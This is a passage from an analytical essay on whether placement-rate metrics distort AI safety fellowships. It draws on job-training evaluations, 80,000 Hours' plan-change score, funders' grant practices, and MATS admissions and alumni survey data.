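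Studies of Job Corps, the largest federal training program for disadvantaged young people, found similar results. The government ranks Job Corps centres on a detailed set of measures. *Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?* used nine years of data from another randomised experiment and found no association between a centre's performance level and its effect on key outcomes. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, tried to fix this by adjusting each centre's figures for the kind of people it enrolled, but the adjusted figures did not track the centres' effects either.

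Heckman and colleagues found one clear exception in the earlier literature, a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. The kinds of people who had jobs and higher wages soon after the program were also the kinds it had helped most. Its participants were fairly similar and all trained for one occupation, so differences between them were less likely to obscure the effect of training.

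These findings all concern measurement error, and they would hold even if no centre had ever changed anything to win an award. They matter for distortion because they remove a common defence of targets, that a program trying to meet its target will do good along the way.

### Did centres pick the easiest people to place?

The most common criticism of JTPA was that centres practised "creaming", admitting people who would have done well anyway. The evidence for this is mixed.

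One study of Tennessee estimated that the placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had enrolled at random. But applicants partly select themselves. Another study, at four centres, found that people with little schooling were often unaware of the program, which staff could do little about. It also found that Black applicants, poorer applicants and those without a high school education were less likely to be enrolled after acceptance, the stage where staff had the most influence.

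Caseworkers at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite of creaming. They favoured applicants with low expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help those who needed it most, even though this hurt the centre's chances of an award. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found this by predicting each applicant's earnings after the program from their background and comparing the predictions with whom the centre accepted. The caseworkers were only slightly better than chance at picking those who would gain most from training. This was one of more than 600 centres, and Heckman and his co-authors warned against generalising from it, but it shows that staff can care about something enough to resist a financial incentive.

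Cragg (1995) compared states with stronger and weaker incentives and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Where incentives were stronger, programs enrolled young people with more work experience, whose earnings rose less after training than those of less experienced trainees. If training caused that difference, centres were distorting admissions by improving their figures with people they could help less. However, Cragg compared earnings before and after the program, with no randomised control group. People with little work experience start with low earnings, and many would have caught up somewhat without training.

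Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, found that when the reward for enrolling a particular demographic group rose, caseworkers took more people from that group, including some with weaker prospects than those they had taken before. Courty and colleagues conclude that such rewards reduce cream-skimming between groups, but that caseworkers can still pick the strongest people within each group.

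Even if creaming was widespread, it probably reduced JTPA's total benefit only slightly. If training raises everyone's earnings by the same amount, the total gain is the same whoever gets a place. Heckman and colleagues estimated that for women the gain was roughly constant from the 20th to the 90th percentile of earnings. Below the 20th percentile it was zero, because those women earned nothing over the 18 months with or without training. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that training doesn't change how people rank against one another. Still, it suggests that favoring better-off applicants in the middle of the range hardly reduced the program's effectiveness, though it did make the program less fair.

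### How far this applies to AI safety programs

The findings on timing probably carry over best to AI safety programs. A job centre could choose a date within 90 days, but the government defined what counted as a job and periodically audited the centres. AI safety programs choose their own dates, definitions and denominators, and mostly publish the result without the underlying data. This gives them more freedom than the job centres had to make a number look good, whether or not they use it.

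The end-of-year manoeuvres are less relevant to AI safety programs because they depended on a fixed threshold and a published formula. A grantmaker who reads a whole application and relies on judgement uses neither. Someone who funds a few dozen programs can also ask follow-up questions that the Department of Labor could not ask 600 centres.

However, fellowships have more at stake than job centres did. A job centre that missed its targets usually lost a bonus of a few percent and kept its regular budget, while a fellowship that fails to impress its main funder might have to close. If a 7% bonus was enough to change when centres ended training, the prospect of losing most of the budget could have a larger effect, provided the funder's decision depends on the reported metric.

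The reassuring result about creaming may not apply to AI safety training at all, because it depends on training having about the same effect on most people. In research, a small number of people may produce most of the value, so the choice of fellows could matter a great deal. The wrong selection criteria would then do more harm, but picking the strongest applicants could be right if training helps them most.

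Staff at AI safety fellowships are also unlikely to resist the incentive as the caseworkers in Corpus Christi did. Those caseworkers wanted to help disadvantaged people, but the placement target pushed them toward less disadvantaged applicants. Fellowship staff who want to reduce the risk from AI will often favour the same talented, experienced applicants who raise the placement rate. Their commitment to the mission would then not counteract the metric, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell which of the two was responsible for a decision.

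AI safety programs have one advantage over job centres, which is that a fellowship can count a PhD place as a placement. This avoids penalising fellows who spend longer learning before they do their best work. A job centre got no credit for adults who went back to education if they had no job on the measurement date.

### 80,000 Hours and its score for career changes

80,000 Hours is a small charity that depends on donors and advises people on how to do good with their careers. It regards AI safety as probably the most pressing problem. Like AI safety programs, it tries to influence decisions whose value only becomes clear years later.

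For several years, 80,000 Hours measured its success in "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". Staff counted the people who said they had changed their career plans because of the organization and weighted each change by how valuable they thought it was. A typical change rated 1 was a pledge to donate part of one's income. Staff would have traded ten changes rated 1 for one rated 10. In online comments, they valued a change rated 1 at about $7,000 in donations and one rated 100 at more than $1 million.

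80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes the target the charity set for 2017, which was to triple its total score within the year while focusing on changes rated 10. These aims conflicted because a change rated 10 took one to three years to bring about, so most of the increase would have had to come from smaller changes. The score also understated the value of the larger changes, and the projects staff had planned were better at producing changes rated 1. The charity dropped the target halfway through the year.

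80,000 Hours thinks it would have been more effective for several months if it had planned better. It improved its introductory career guide and general articles when it could have written specialist material for the people most likely to make large changes. This looks like mild distortion, since staff spent time on work that suited the target but that they later considered less valuable. It might also have been ordinary poor planning, because the charity chose the projects and the target together and neither clearly caused the other. No funder had imposed the target, and the charity corrected the problem within months. It then added ratings of 100 and 1,000 so that the score would give more weight to large changes.

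A later entry in the list resembles the multitask problem, in which people neglect whatever they don't measure. 80,000 Hours admits that it concentrated on filling skill shortages and producing plan changes, and paid too little attention to its effects on the culture of effective altruism. It now thinks these effects, though hard to measure, could plausibly matter more in the long run. The score was one reason for this neglect, but staff also thought other organisations were better placed to guide the community, and worried about making newcomers feel that the advice was not for them.

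The most serious problem with the score was that it gave 80,000 Hours too much credit. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the most valuable career changes in the charity's 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the charity than the review had claimed. Many already had ties to effective altruism and might have changed careers through friends or other organisations. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the charity's impact on these changes by a factor of two.

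80,000 Hours re-examined its records and found that five career changes it had rated at 100 or more no longer met its standard. It said it was unsure how far to revise its estimates, but that its new standard was similar to Cotra's. The people had changed careers, but the charity had overestimated its part in their decisions. This was a measurement error and did not affect the quality of the advice. The placement rates of AI safety programs can contain the same error.

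One error made the charity's results look worse than they were. In 2018, staff gradually became stricter about which changes deserved a 10, and as a result reported about 20% too few of them. Without clear written rules, a count can drift by that much even when nobody is trying to impress donors.

80,000 Hours concluded that it had put a lot of work into the score "even though many of the donors didn't find it useful". The work took scarce staff time, and staff often didn't find the score useful for setting priorities either. This counts against a simple story in which donors reward a number and a program tries to raise it. So does the fact that the most damaging check on the score came from an analyst at a grantmaker.

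In 2019, 80,000 Hours also put the equivalent of about one year of full-time work into two replacement systems, one for rating many changes quickly and one for investigating the most valuable ones in depth. Staff were still unsure whether the quick ratings were a good guide to the most valuable changes, and thought the new systems missed a substantial part of the organization's impact.

### Metrics for local groups

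A metric can also influence people outside the organisation that uses it. In an online discussion of the 80,000 Hours score, one critic worried less about the charity's internal use of the score than about others adopting it to guide their own decisions or judge their own work. Staff replied that they rated large changes case by case, which made the score harder to game but also harder to explain. They added that their short public descriptions of the ratings were never meant as career advice. About a quarter of the top-rated changes involved jobs at effective altruism organisations, and readers could have concluded that these were the jobs that counted.

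A related dispute concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours. The Centre gave grants to people who ran local groups, and some people claimed that it judged the groups by how many members reached interviews for high-impact jobs. Organisers complained about this, and staff replied that other outcomes counted as well.

Organisers' objections to such a criterion are understandable, because an organiser could do well on it by coaching the two or three members who were about to apply for jobs, while neglecting first-year students who might contribute more in ten years. But the complaints are not evidence that organisers did this. Showing distortion would require data on how groups spent their time before and after they learned of the criterion, or a comparison of groups that depended on the grants with similar groups that didn't.

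The staff's reply also doesn't fully answer the concern. Even if interviews were only one of several considerations, organisers could still have concluded that they mattered most, because counting interviews is much easier than measuring whether a group has helped its members think more clearly about what to do with their lives.

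## Whether funders reward the numbers

Job training centres could read their state's funding formula in advance. AI safety funders don't seem to use one, so the only evidence of whether a fellowship's funding depends on its placement rate is what funders ask for and whom they fund. That evidence is patchy. It suggests that the main funder cares about how many careers its grants change, but mostly relies on its own private judgement of each program.

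### What the programs publish

The audit of 17 programs mentioned earlier is the most systematic look at how they support their claims. Its author, who has no stake in any of them, used AI to search the programs' public material, then checked every figure against the live page. The counts were low:

| What the program has published | Programs (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
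| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Outcome measures it had chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Kairos accounts for four of the 17 entries because the audit lists it separately from its programs SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project, a workshop series it took over. Counting the four as one would not change the zeros.

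Programs that discuss what would have happened without them rely on their own participants' answers. MATS, one of the more open programs, disclosed that 46% of alumni answered its survey. It also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines two quite different answers.

The most impressive percentages tend to appear in the least careful documents. LASR's 90% appears only in recruitment posts and Talos's 70% only in an appeal for donations, and neither organisation has published a report on its results. MATS and ARENA have published reports, with more modest figures and some discussion of their limitations. Several organisations also gave different figures in different places for measures such as how many fellows get job offers. The auditor did not name them and assumed they had updated only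 some of their pages.

This suggests the headline figures are partly marketing to people other than the main funder. A recruitment post is for applicants, and a public appeal is for donors who may not know the program well. If a 90% placement rate helps LASR attract good applicants, LASR has a reason to keep the rate high whatever its funders think.

The audit covers only what programs disclose publicly, and funders may see more. ML4Good, which was not one of the 17 programs audited, had already written an impact assessment for a funding application but published it only after the audit appeared. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but has no comparison group.

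### Money and disclosure

The auditor also noticed that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work part-time on research projects, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It is the only one of the 17 that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate. BlueDot has raised $35 million and publishes its 25% figure without defining an "impactful role".

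The director of MATS replied that this was a selection effect. AI Safety Camp probably commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while programs with plenty of money had no strong reason to do the same. The director added that MATS has more money than any other program and tries to share a lot of data. The objection is fair. The auditor also considered MATS one of the most transparent programs, and supported the pattern with a few examples without comparing budgets across all 17 programs.

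But the reply concedes that the well-funded programs got their money without having to publish rigorous evidence. Funders may be impressed by headline figures and not check them, which would support the worry about metrics. Or they may ignore those figures because they know the programs much better than the public does, which would weaken that worry.

AI Safety Camp's case fits the second explanation somewhat better. The research firm Arb assessed the camp, but the assessment did not bring it a major grant. Arb was also open about the camp's main weakness. People who join are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to make a big step into the field may not have needed the camp.

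In an online discussion of the camp's funding, one sceptic objected that the camp had paid for the assessment. Most of the sceptic's other doubts had little to do with the camp's outcome figures. They concerned, among other things, the camp's recent papers, which had appeared in less selective venues, and a co-founder's posts, which some researchers regard as crankery. The co-founder replied that the sceptic was relying heavily on prestige, which a program can cultivate to attract busy mentors and "picky grantmakers", and which the camp had chosen not to pursue. If the major funders shared the sceptic's doubts, better placement figures would hardly have helped. But the funders haven't explained their decisions, and they may have found the camp less valuable than other programs.

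### What funders ask for

In its standing call for work on AI risk, Coefficient Giving asks applicants about themselves, their organisation and the activities they want funded, but does not name an outcome metric or a scoring rule. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, an older list from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, includes cost-effectiveness alongside the quality of the grantee's leadership, the grant's place in the wider field and any reservations staff have.

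The clearest example of a funder using a number in grant decisions comes from another team at Coefficient Giving, which funds career programs across many causes, including global health and animal welfare. In 2026 it held an open call, received 474 applications and awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations. The most common grants were for career advice programs linked to effective altruism and for fellowships in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) says staff "explicitly evaluated" these programs by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about for their budget.

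This is close to rewarding placements per dollar. The ratio was a forecast, but past results are an obvious basis for one, and the team had listed track record among its criteria. Other Coefficient Giving funds expected to support up to 16 more of the applicants, which meant fewer than one in ten would get any funding, so a modest difference in the forecast could decide whether a program got a grant.

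The same team says that success in three to five years could include more than 1,000 career changes a year across its grantees. Coefficient Giving asked in its strategy whether it was "being drawn too much toward what's easier to evaluate". Staff were comparing career work with fundraising for charities, and they considered career work harder to measure, so the question was not a criticism of placement metrics. They also had not settled how much to value different kinds of career change. This matters for the incentive because a simple count would favour programs that produce many small changes.

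This shows that someone at the field's largest funder considers such a ratio a reasonable way to choose between programs, but not that the team responsible for most AI safety training grants uses the same one.

### How Coefficient Giving evaluates AI safety programs

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes surveys that the AI safety team ran in 2020 and 2023 of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the second, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers, without being prompted about particular programs. Sixty percent named something the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

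A survey like this gives programs different incentives from a placement rate. A fellowship can improve its placement rate by admitting people who already have job offers, but those people are less likely to name the fellowship as one of the main influences on their career. However, the team found some respondents through organisations it funds, and Bergal acknowledges that people may have had those organisations in mind because the organisations' funder was asking.

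The survey results evidently did not determine which programs got funded. About 2% of respondents named MATS and about 2% named BlueDot's online course, but both are now among the team's largest grantees. The team had good reason not to follow the ranking, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started.

The director of MATS also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated the program's impact several times in great detail and never published the results. MATS benefits if people believe this, but the claim fits what the funder says about itself. Muehlhauser (2026), in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, mentions access to private information about grantees and their impact, and the careers team's policy is not to publish its assessments of individual grantees.

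The director argued that these investigations might be better than independent ones, because judging a safety program requires detailed knowledge of the research and Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who have it. Others replied that grantmakers choose among grants, which is different from measuring what a program caused, and that few people in AI safety have any training in impact evaluation. Outsiders can't tell who is right while the investigations remain private. If the investigations are as thorough as the director says, a headline percentage on a website would add little to what the funder already knows.

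Even a much better number might not affect whether a funder gives another grant to a program it has supported for years. Claire wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) that the team was spending less time on evaluation because it expected most of what it wanted to fund to be good enough. Claire also thought the team had asked grantees for too much information for too long. Donors to 80,000 Hours had similarly shown little interest in its score.

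Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient Giving renews grants for AI work, it puts special effort into "ambitiously scaling-up the best performers". A program that wants to grow therefore has good reason to look like one of them. This is evidence that programs seen as performing well get larger grants, but only weak evidence that programs with high placement rates do, because Muehlhauser doesn't say how staff identify the best performers.

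### The $50 million grant to Kairos

The auditor wrote that Kairos had raised $50 million on the strength of a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. If so, this is an example of a funder rewarding a weak number.

Kairos gives a different account, in which 80 is the number of successes it found among all its past participants, not the number of people it examined. It cites the retrospective as a sign that its earlier strategy worked, but doesn't say that Coefficient Giving relied on it or had even seen it before deciding. Kairos claims that a large fraction of these careers are mostly due to its programs, citing surveys from before and after the programs and the many people who had dealt with no other AI safety program. This evidence is better than a count alone, but it doesn't include a comparison group.

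Kairos's grant announcement is better evidence that a funder can influence a program's design. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for "pushing us to be ambitious" and for substantially shaping its strategy. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 when it announced the grant, and it wants 18 by the end of the year. It plans more workshops, an incubator for new organisations and more support for generalists, meaning people who can run projects and organisations.

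Kairos plans to put less effort into keeping SPAR's costs down and to hire research managers to help inexperienced mentors. Both changes will probably raise the cost per participant, which would be an odd choice if the funder were mainly paying for headcount. A funder that liked large numbers might well encourage this much growth, but Kairos gives an explanation that seems more natural than an attempt to improve a metric. It says it changed course because it had more confidence in its own abilities, could get more funding, and had come to think that the field was short of generalists.

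The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is a similar example. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought fellowships had a strong track record in AI safety and suggested that the institute start one. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice, along with a grant, persuaded it to go ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

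In both cases, a funder changed what an organisation did by discussing strategy with it and then paying for the result. Neither organisation reports redesigning a program to suit a funder's metric, and the audit doesn't describe any program that did this. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a program would gain little by admitting it publicly.

### Judgement without a formula

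Grantmakers describe a process that leaves a lot of room for personal judgement. In its guide to grantmaking, 80,000 Hours tells people considering the job that they will mostly use heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Since applicants may skew their data, grantmakers also talk to neutral experts or people who have worked with the applicants. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author, but these ties create no obvious motive to make the process sound less rigorous than it is.

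The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to work similarly. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post who has sometimes made grants for the fund said it brings in temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars on common-sense grounds, such as an organisation seeming good and underfunded.

The head of an AI policy advocacy group has criticised this informality. The critic looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The critic also complained of never learning what the group's donors expected for their money, such as how many meetings with congressional officials or edits to legislation. The critic sent the criticism to all five funders before publishing it, and says that none of their corrections changed the main point, that the funders judge applications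 informally and subjectively.

The critic had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, which scored each application against a written rubric. A program could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance, for example, and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The critic would let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why. Such rubrics make favouritism harder and let applicants see why they lost. They also show applicants exactly which numbers to raise, much as the rules for job training centres did. The critic was mainly concerned with policy grants, but if the description also holds for training programs, those programs have no published target.

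Private judgement doesn't remove the incentive to look good, however. In the earlier example, quality and luck vary equally across programs. If each has a variance of 1, a grantmaker who sees only the placement rate should give it a weight of one half when estimating quality. A program that inflates its rate by one unit therefore raises the grantmaker's estimate by half a unit.

If the grantmaker also investigates the program privately, with an error variance of only 1/4, the best weights are proportional to the inverse of each variance, which gives 1 for the average program, 1 for the placement rate and 4 for the investigation. The placement rate's share of the total weight falls to one sixth, so inflating it helps the program only a third as much as before. But the investigation's share is two thirds, so a program that makes a falsely good impression on the grantmaker gains more than it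 would have gained from an equally large inflation of the placement rate before the investigation was added.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how hard it is to make a falsely good impression. It should be quite hard if the grantmaker reads the fellows' papers and talks to their later employers. It is easier if the grantmaker mostly hears about the program from mutual friends, or is impressed by famous mentors and a few star alumni. In that case, a program may put its effort into being well known among the people grantmakers consult, and a less connected program could miss out on funding even if it trains people better.

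Grantmakers have their own reasons to favor impressive numbers. In 2022, Claire worried about "measurability bias", partly because people in the field gain status by reporting measurable results. Claire thought this bias could lead the team to fund very large numbers of people or work with prestigious ones, rather than give more targeted help to exceptionally promising individuals. Claire also expected to rely more on trust and metrics as the team grew, because forming a personal view of each project would become harder.

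How much money each grantmaker handles also matters, because someone with less time for each grant will be more tempted to go by a simple number. The team had four people and committed about $60 million in 2021. According to Bergal, it had grown to 11 people by early 2026 and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so the amount per person was roughly the same. That amount may be rising, since Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams to move more than $30 million in the first year. He also says staff can't look into every grantee's new funding needs every few months.

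Grantmakers also have to convince whoever approves the grant. 80,000 Hours notes that some must persuade donors directly, and that donors usually know less about the field and care more about whether a grant excites them, so the case has to be especially clear and "legible". A high placement rate helps make that case even if the grantmaker chose the program for other reasons. A program could therefore be right that its funding depends partly on its placement rate, even if the grantmaker who knows the program best gave that rate little weight.

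## Choosing candidates who are easy to place

If a fellowship's staff believe that its placement rate affects its funding, the easiest way for them to raise the rate is through admissions. The rate counts every fellow who goes on to work in the field, including those who would have done so anyway. An applicant with two safety papers and friends at several safety organisations is more likely to raise it than a talented physicist who is new to the subject, even if the program would help the physicist far more.

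Suppose a fellowship has 20 places and 40 applicants, 20 of type A and 20 of type B. Among type A applicants, 90% would find a job in AI safety after the fellowship and 80% would find one without it. Among type B applicants, 50% would find one after the fellowship and 15% without it. For now, assume that the fellowship doesn't help anyone find a job sooner.

| | Admit only type A | Admit only type B |
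|---|---|---|
| Placements the program reports | 18 | 10 |
| Fellows who would have found a job anyway | 16 | 3 |
| Placements the program causes | 2 | 7 |
| Placement rate | 90% | 50% |

The program looks much better if it admits type A applicants, but more people end up in AI safety if it admits type B. If it admits type A, 18 of them and 3 of the rejected type B applicants enter the field, for a total of 21. If it admits type B, 10 of them and 16 of the rejected type A applicants do, for a total of 26.

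This doesn't settle whom to admit, because some researchers are worth more to the field than others. If a type A placement is worth v times as much as a type B placement, admitting type A adds 2v and admitting type B adds 7, so type A is the better choice if v is more than 3.5. That could easily be true in research. 80,000 Hours once valued its best career changes at more than a hundred times its typical ones, although the averages of two groups of applicants would differ by much less.

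If a safety team hires a fellow and would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the field gains only the difference between them. This lowers the value of both types, probably more for whichever type has more close substitutes.

Nobody knows what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay compiled records of more than 600 fellowship alumni and listed questions that others could answer with them, including this one, which Clay called the "Golden Egg". The auditor of the 17 programs could find no one who had answered it.

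The applicants least likely to succeed alone don't necessarily gain the most from a program either. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes an experiment with reminders to students to renew their financial aid applications. Sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply worked significantly worse than choosing students by the estimated effect of a reminder, because reminders did most for students who were already close to applying. A fellowship is a much stronger intervention than a reminder, but it too might do little for people who are several years of study away from a research job. *Screening (and creaming?) applicants to job training programs* (Bell and Orr, 2002) found that seven American programs for welfare recipients had picked the most able applicants, and that this made no systematic difference to how much the training helped.

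### What MATS alumni would have done otherwise

The most detailed public evidence on this question is in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports a survey MATS ran in early to mid 2024. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied.

Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni. The true share of all alumni doing such work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share remains quite uncertain because more than half of the alumni didn't reply.

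By coincidence, 78% is also the share who said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. An answer of "possibly" gives the program little credit. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% presumably excludes the others. The question was also about publications rather than careers. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and someone could have written such a post because of MATS but still have found the same job without the program.

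The survey's questions about jobs were less direct. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. But a program can contribute to an application that would have succeeded anyway.

The auditor thought the most significant finding was that 30% would have come to MATS without a stipend. The auditor argued that people willing to do safety research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS might be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as the effect of its training.

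But fellows may also have more ordinary reasons to come unpaid. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have done the program unpaid, and MATS asked some of those who had named low figures to explain. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to return to, and the free housing, food and office space. Some expected to earn little while changing fields. The alumni also answered knowing how the program had turned out, and those who had gained a great deal from it would be especially willing to have done it for nothing. The 30% shows that many fellows were keen and could afford to come, but it is weak evidence about what they would have done instead.

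MATS asked its 63 fellows about that more directly at the start of its winter 2023–24 program, before their experience of it could affect their answers. If MATS hadn't existed, 24% expected they would have spent the winter on alignment research without a mentor, and 13% with one. Another 21% expected they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% that they would have taken classes. So more than a third expected to do alignment research that winter even without MATS.

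This makes the survey's 78% look less impressive. That figure counts independent alignment research as a good outcome, but about a quarter of the later cohort expected to do such research without MATS. Their research might have been much worse without the program, and their plans covered only one winter, so they may not reflect longer-term careers. Still, the answers suggest that the fellows were a mixture, with a good number closer to type A than to type B.

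### Getting people into the field sooner

The director of MATS accepts part of this criticism. In reply to the audit, the director wrote that the program's main goal is to speed talented people into AI safety careers, and that it doesn't aim for every hire to depend on the program. MATS therefore deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them everything they need to succeed. The director also argued that these people would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a safety organisation.

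That is a good reason to think few fellows turn down such jobs to attend. It doesn't show that they would have stayed out of the field without the program, because an applicant with no offer in May could well have one by December. Even then, the program could have started their careers half a year earlier, a benefit the first calculation didn't count.

Suppose the program starts the careers of all fellows who would have found a job anyway six months earlier. Admitting type A now adds two whole careers and 16 half-years, while type B adds seven whole careers and three half-years. The comparison depends on how many years of safety work still matter. The director thinks time is short and expects AI to reach human-level general ability within a few years.

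| Years of work that matter | Years added by admitting type A | Years added by admitting type B | Type A is better if its work is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 71.5 | 2.6 times type B's |
| 5 | 18 | 36.5 | 2.0 times type B's |
| 3 | 14 | 22.5 | 1.6 times type B's |
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 0.85 times type B's |

Type A looks better the less time is left, and if only one year matters, type A is the better choice even if both types do equally valuable work. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have a coherent reason to choose applicants who are nearly ready, whether or not any funder looks at placement rates.

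But six months is probably an overestimate. In the alumni survey, 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. MATS published no similar figure for jobs. If the average gain were one month, type A's work would have to be worth 2.9 times type B's in the three-year case. The program also takes 12 weeks, so it delays anyone who could have started a job immediately, although they do research during the program.

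A placement rate can't support or undermine the director's argument, because it measures what share of alumni have jobs, not how soon they got them.

### Mentors choose the fellows

The director's other defence is that mentors, not MATS staff, decide whom to admit. Mentors are unpaid volunteers, and the director calls them the program's main client. The best mentors only want to work with the best applicants, and MATS cannot make them take anyone else.

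According to MATS, one mentor accepted nobody in summer 2023 because no application met their standards. The following winter, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and 95% of them said an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. MATS concluded that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant".

Mentors gain little from a high placement rate. They want people who will do good research with them for three months, and such people also tend to be easy to hire. So MATS would probably admit many type A applicants even if no funder had asked where its alumni work.

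MATS chooses its mentors, and funders have some influence over that choice. MATS said its funding for winter 2023–24 was "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors". This gives a program a reason to recruit mentors whom funders admire. That incentive is separate from the placement rate, but it could favour the same kinds of research.

The claim that mentors' time is scarce also needs some qualification. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS planned to admit only 80. Twelve advisers rated the prospective mentors, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, along with some who scored between 5 and 7 and would make the research more varied.

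So there were enough willing mentors, but too few places and perhaps too few mentors whom the advisers rated highly. This justifies giving the most sought-after mentors the strongest applicants, but other mentors could still take people from further outside the field in a separate stream. AI Safety Camp does something like this, accepting less experienced project leads so that it can run a much bigger program.

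Mentors also no longer see every application. In MATS's summer 2026 admissions, a language model screened about 2,200 applicants and scored those who passed. Only about 600 reached the stage where mentors ranked them, according to an unsigned analysis that appears to be the program's own (MATS, 2026). Whoever designs the scoring now has a large say in who gets in.

For empirical research, research skills made up half of the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the research they were applying to do. An outstanding researcher from a distant field could therefore get at most 80% of the maximum score. This favours people already close to AI safety. It is also what one would do to find people who can be useful within 12 weeks.

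Earlier involvement in the field mattered little by itself. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compared applicants whom at least one mentor ranked with those whom none did. When one applicant was drawn at random from each group, the ranked one had more kinds of earlier AI safety involvement about 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), barely above the 50% expected by chance. This counts against the idea that MATS simply admits insiders. However, the measure is crude, because it gives three superficial activities more weight than one serious one. A reference from an AI safety organisation also helped applicants more than other kinds of reference did.

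Applicants' views mattered more. MATS asked them to put a list of AI risks in order and scored how closely their answers matched its own order. Mentors ranked 15% of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 4% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. A program therefore has reason to favor high scorers both on merit and because they should be easier to place. Żurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that fellows who care less about the mission may be less likely to stay in the field, but a program can make more difference to them if they do stay. Choosing committed people should raise the placement rate, but it may reduce the share of placements that the program causes. It should also reduce the number of fellows who use their training to make AI more powerful.

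### When a few fellows matter most

MATS also justifies its high bar by saying that a few fellows may produce most of the value. After the summer 2023 program, its staff wrote that the top one to five of the 60 fellows had plausibly produced most of the program's impact. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good made a similar argument in reply to the audit. They said ML4Good might admit 15 people but runs the program mostly for the best three, who often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined. It admits the others because it can't tell exactly who the best three will be, and because a larger group lowers the cost per person.

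The auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. They will achieve a great deal, but the program may deserve little credit for it. The program may make more difference to applicants near the cutoff.

This is a good answer if a program can only get people into the field, but a weaker one if the program also makes them better researchers. Suppose one of the 20 type A fellows will do 50 times as much good as an ordinary researcher, and would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship makes that person just 10% more effective, it adds the equivalent of five ordinary researchers. The two placements it causes bring the total to seven, the same as admitting type B. A program can also add value by getting work started sooner. One founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought its research agenda would probably have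 emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

The argument also depends on programs being able to recognise exceptional people in advance, and the evidence that they can is poor. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from the fellows' applications. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort, and the analysis concludes that precise ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". The auditor cites a senior researcher who looked back at first impressions of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

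ML4Good's experience is more encouraging, at least for identifying weaker candidates. The person who selects its participants couldn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted turning out to be among the best. MATS likewise found that its scoring worked best at identifying applicants whom no mentor would want. Both findings suggest that programs can rule out people who are unlikely to succeed, but can't reliably predict who among the rest will excel. If so, the long-tail argument justifies a high minimum standard, but gives little reason to prefer the most impressive records among applicants who meet it. A program looking for rare talent might do better to take chances on unusual people within that group.

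### Screening as a service to employers

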